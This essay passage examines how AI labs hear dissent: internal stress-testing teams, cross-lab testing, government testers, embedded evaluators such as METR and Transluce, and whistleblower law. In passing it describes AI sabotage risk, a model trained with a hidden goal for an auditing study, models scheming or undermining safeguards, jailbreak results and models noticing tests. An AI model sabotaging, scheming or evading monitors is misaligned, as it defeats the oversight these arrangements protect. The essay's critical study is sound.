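Even people who share their evidence can disagree about how much is enough. After LIGO's detection in 2015, some members wanted to wait for a second wave before announcing the first. Others replied that a signal so soon after switching on the new detectors meant more would follow. Another probable detection settled the argument within weeks, but if such waves had been rarer, the collaboration might have argued for years.

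A disagreement can also end without anyone finding the mistake. In 2008 the DØ collaboration reported a new particle. A year later CDF found what seemed to be the same particle, but nearly 2% lighter, a difference far too large for the stated errors to explain. A later measurement at CERN matched CDF's. DØ looked for the particle again in new data and found no significant sign of it. In 2015 its members wrote that they still couldn't find an error in their original work but that, given the other two results, people should disregard that work.

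## What AI labs have set up to hear disagreement

Outsiders can't check a lab's unreleased model unless the lab lets them use it, so most of a lab's critics are people it has hired or invited. These critics differ in who chose them, who pays them, what they may see and publish, and whether anyone has to act on what they find.

### Critics on the payroll

Since January 2024, Anthropic has had an alignment stress-testing team that looks for ways the company's safety methods could fail. In 2025 the team reviewed the company's pilot risk report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes against its developers' intentions. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by one of the report's writers, says the team had all the same information as the writers, checked the facts and reanalysed many of the results. The team disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion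 that the risk was very low.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that drafting the report and working with the reviewers led them to substantially revise their account of how sabotage might happen, and supported changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. They did not accept every objection. They published both the report and the reviews without waiting for everyone to agree, so readers can see where the reviewers had doubts, which a single agreed document would have hidden.

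A damning review in the pilot would not have held up a release, though. Anthropic stated that its safety policy did not yet require such a report for that model. The team went on to review the 2026 report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Its members are better placed than a devil's advocate because some of them really hold the doubts they are paid to raise. Evan Hubinger, one of the pilot's two internal reviewers, said publicly that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But the company selects and pays them, and they work beside the people they criticise.

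METR, the outside reviewer, also approved the pilot's conclusion. It had received an unredacted draft of the internal review before finishing its own (METR, 2025). The draft probably helped METR find weak points, but it could also have influenced METR's judgment, so the two approvals are less independent than they look. Anthropic could have asked METR for a first opinion before sending the draft.

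Anthropic has also planted a fault to test whether its critics could find it, as LIGO did. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what it was. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Outside testers have usually had the same limited access as the fourth team.

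OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its Safety Advisory Group, but that group's job isn't to attack the company's argument. Google's technical reports on its Gemini models describe "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the development team runs before a release. The group tells the developers its general findings but keeps its test questions secret, so that they can't train a model to pass them. Unlike Anthropic's reviews, these evaluations don't give the public a signed account of what the group thought.

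### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Each relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so the tests could run. The models were already on the market, so neither company could have stopped a launch.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions and still made many mistakes on the rest. Part of the jailbreak result came from errors by OpenAI's automatic grader. After OpenAI allowed for those errors, Claude did as well as OpenAI's o3 in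 one scenario. Testing an unfamiliar model can expose flaws in the test as well as in the model.

Anthropic reported that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. VentureBeat similarly concluded from the two reports that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks and general chat models were more open to misuse.

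It is hard to tell how much of this each company already knew. OpenAI wrote that the good results for its reasoning models matched its own findings, and that the weaknesses generally matched problems it was already working on. It valued some of Anthropic's stranger scenarios, including ones about whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", because they covered areas its own tests did not prioritise. Neither company's public summary clearly identifies a serious fault that the other had missed.

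A competitor has no loyalty to the lab it is testing and has a commercial reason to find faults. However, each company was about to have its own models judged by the other, which may have encouraged politeness. Both also employed people from the same small field, and OpenAI noted that many of Anthropic's tests were close to its own research agenda. Two labs that look for the same dangers can confirm each other's results and still miss dangers that neither has thought to test for.

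### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute are government bodies that test advanced models. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, that it had worked with both, and with METR and two other private organisations. It gave its outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. OpenAI describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation", which is one of the dangers of a close-knit lab.

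Taxpayers fund these bodies, so they don't need a lab's business. They have also given labs unwelcome news. On 3 August 2026, the British institute told OpenAI about the unauthorised actions in its hacking tests, two of which involved an OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two governments' testers with concrete improvements to the company's systems.

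But neither body was set up with the power to block a launch, and both depend on labs for early access. They also hire from the labs and from the research groups where labs recruit, because few other people have the skills.

### Evaluators who work inside a lab

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access to internal data and staff. The idea spread quickly in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September, Anthropic promised to give outsiders lasting access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise.

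Later that month, companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce them in court. Koch (2026) objects in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that a company under a voluntary system shares only what it wants to.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun work under the new arrangement. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the terms are generous. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but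 it can remove information in narrow categories, such as customers' data or details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Anthropic had a broader right to remove material from the assessment METR published in November, perhaps because that work began under an older agreement. METR's next reports should show whether the narrower categories make a difference.

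OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether training encourages models to undermine safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.
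- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

These assessors get much more access than outside testers usually do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, many transcripts, and documents from the company's safety cases. Transluce says its access is still not like an employee's, and it will report publicly which requests for further access OpenAI refused. It takes no fee, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

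OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released. If Transluce found that an internal model deceives its users in one task out of twenty, the public report could not mention it, even if OpenAI's staff were already relying on that model to write code and run experiments.

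The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, that committee can halt a release. Transluce therefore has a route to people with the power to act, which most outside critics have lacked. But the committee doesn't have to act on the findings, and its board has divided duties. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company.

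### Who may talk to the evaluators

The strongest complaints about OpenAI's programme concern outsiders' limited access to employees and their internal conversations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

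Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also prevent it from publishing what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

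Suppose Ines worked at OpenAI and wanted to tell an Apollo evaluator about her strange transcript. If she weren't on the approved list, her employer would learn of the approach before she had explained it. She might decide to wait until she was more certain, especially after OpenAI dismissed a colleague whose job included talking to METR. If she were on the list, her tip could be very useful, because Apollo might find the transcript in the records and publish the result without relying on her word.

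OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A company has some reason to control who discusses secret research with visitors, but it could protect that research by requiring assessors to keep it confidential, without learning which employees are worried.

Slack access would also help because old messages might contain questions that someone asked and then dropped, which evaluators wouldn't hear in a formal interview if staff gave only the view they had settled on.

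Before OpenAI announced its terms, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The document calls for evaluators to have the access of highly privileged employees, private conversations with staff, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues even if their report is unfavourable. It also calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the lab, and for labs to let them communicate freely with the board. OpenAI's pilots meet some of these conditions, for example by giving Transluce a route to the board committee, but fall short on access and private conversations.

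Short visits are another weakness. Assessors who visit for six weeks can judge whether today's tests are good, but not whether staff quietly relax their standards over the next five releases. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

No published term requires either company to change its plans in response to an embedded evaluator's findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little effect on decisions. Publishing findings gives evaluators some influence, because a lab that ignores a public warning will look worse if something goes wrong. That influence is weakest for the unreleased models that outsiders most need to know about.

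### Anonymous reports and the law

Staff can also object without going through an evaluator. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and said it would send complaints about that officer to the board. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns lets staff question how the company carries out its Preparedness Framework, as well as report violations.

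These channels are easiest to use when somebody has broken a rule, but many safety errors, like NASA's, happen without anyone breaking one. Ines's team has followed its test plan, so she could report only that the plan may be wrong.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. A developer of the most advanced models may not punish a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. To be protected, the employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least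 quarterly.

The law leaves large gaps:

- It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who stumbles on a problem may not qualify, and neither may a contractor.
- Catastrophic risk means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A model that flatters lonely users would probably fall outside it.
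- An embedded evaluator from a nonprofit is not on the list of protected recipients, and nor is a journalist.
- The act forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. A shared, sincere mistake is therefore unlikely to be a violation.

European law protects more kinds of people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. People may go to the press if the authorities fail to respond in time or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reports in November 2025. But the directive protects reports of legal breaches, not every doubt about a model, and it is less clear how far it helps someone employed in San Francisco. Google DeepMind's London staff have to rely on British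 law, which protects certain disclosures about danger to health or safety.

OpenAI uses a single governance framework to meet both the Californian act and the EU's code of practice, so meeting the formal requirements is evidently manageable. There is little public evidence of whether worried staff use the reporting channels. California's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of whistleblowers' reports every year, starting in 2027. A low number of reports will be hard to interpret, as it was on Edmondson's hospital wards, because it could mean either that there were few problems or that few people were willing to report them.

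### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stress-testing team | Low: the company hires and pays its members | Same information as the writers of the pilot report | Published a critique; its advice doesn't bind the company |
| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other | Competitors, but each was also being tested | Released models with some safeguards relaxed | Published results; no say over releases |
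| Government testers | Public money, though labs grant early access | Varies; sometimes models before release | Can warn a lab, but not block a launch |
| METR inside Anthropic | No cash fee, but free use of models; the lab can end access | Close to that of the lab's own risk assessors | Publishes, subject to narrow redactions |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI approves its staff | Selected models, tests and transcripts | Publishes on released models; full findings go to a board committee that can halt a release |
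| Whistleblowing under SB 53 | The employee decides to speak | Whatever the employee's job reveals | The law forbids retaliation; nobody has to stop a release |

None of these critics has both wide access and the power to stop a launch, and the ones with the most access are also the most dependent on the lab's goodwill.

### Outsiders with the same beliefs

Whistleblower protection and anonymous channels counter the pressure of loyalty but not likeness, because they help only people who already have a doubt.

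Embedded evaluators can help with both problems, but only if more than their employer sets them apart from the lab's staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR does not meet this condition. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges also objects to METR's free use of labs' models and traces some of its funding to a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR had only about 35 employees, so the six at Anthropic would be about a sixth of its staff, working within a company of thousands.

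Some of this is guilt by association. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it should be able to survive losing a lab's favour. In its critical review of Anthropic's February report, METR also pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", a detail that a reviewer who was mainly protecting friends would probably have let pass.

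Shared assumptions between a lab and its outside reviewer are harder to rule out than favouritism. In its published reviews of four Anthropic risk reports, from the 2025 pilot to August 2026, METR criticised the reasoning but agreed each time that the risk was low. That conclusion may have been right, but the reviews would look much the same if METR and Anthropic shared a mistaken idea of which dangers matter. METR's main objection to the report on Opus 4.6 was that the model might have noticed it was being tested (METR, 2026). Most of the field, including Anthropic, shares that worry.

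Choosing evaluators from elsewhere has its own drawbacks. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture's staff are less likely to have learned about AI from the same papers and friends as Anthropic's. But Accenture sells services built on Anthropic's models, and the two companies announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025. That partnership is in tension with the AI Evaluator Forum's rule about other business. METR refuses Anthropic's fees but comes from a similar community.

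OpenAI's four choices are mostly specialists in alignment, monitoring or the inner workings of models. They are well equipped to find a scheming model, but perhaps less likely to ask whether a well-behaved one is harming its users, though Transluce also works on child safety. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks labs to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with staff. A lab could run a small test of whether varied expertise helps by giving the same transcripts to a METR researcher and to someone who studies everyday harms, and keeping their notes separate until both had finished.
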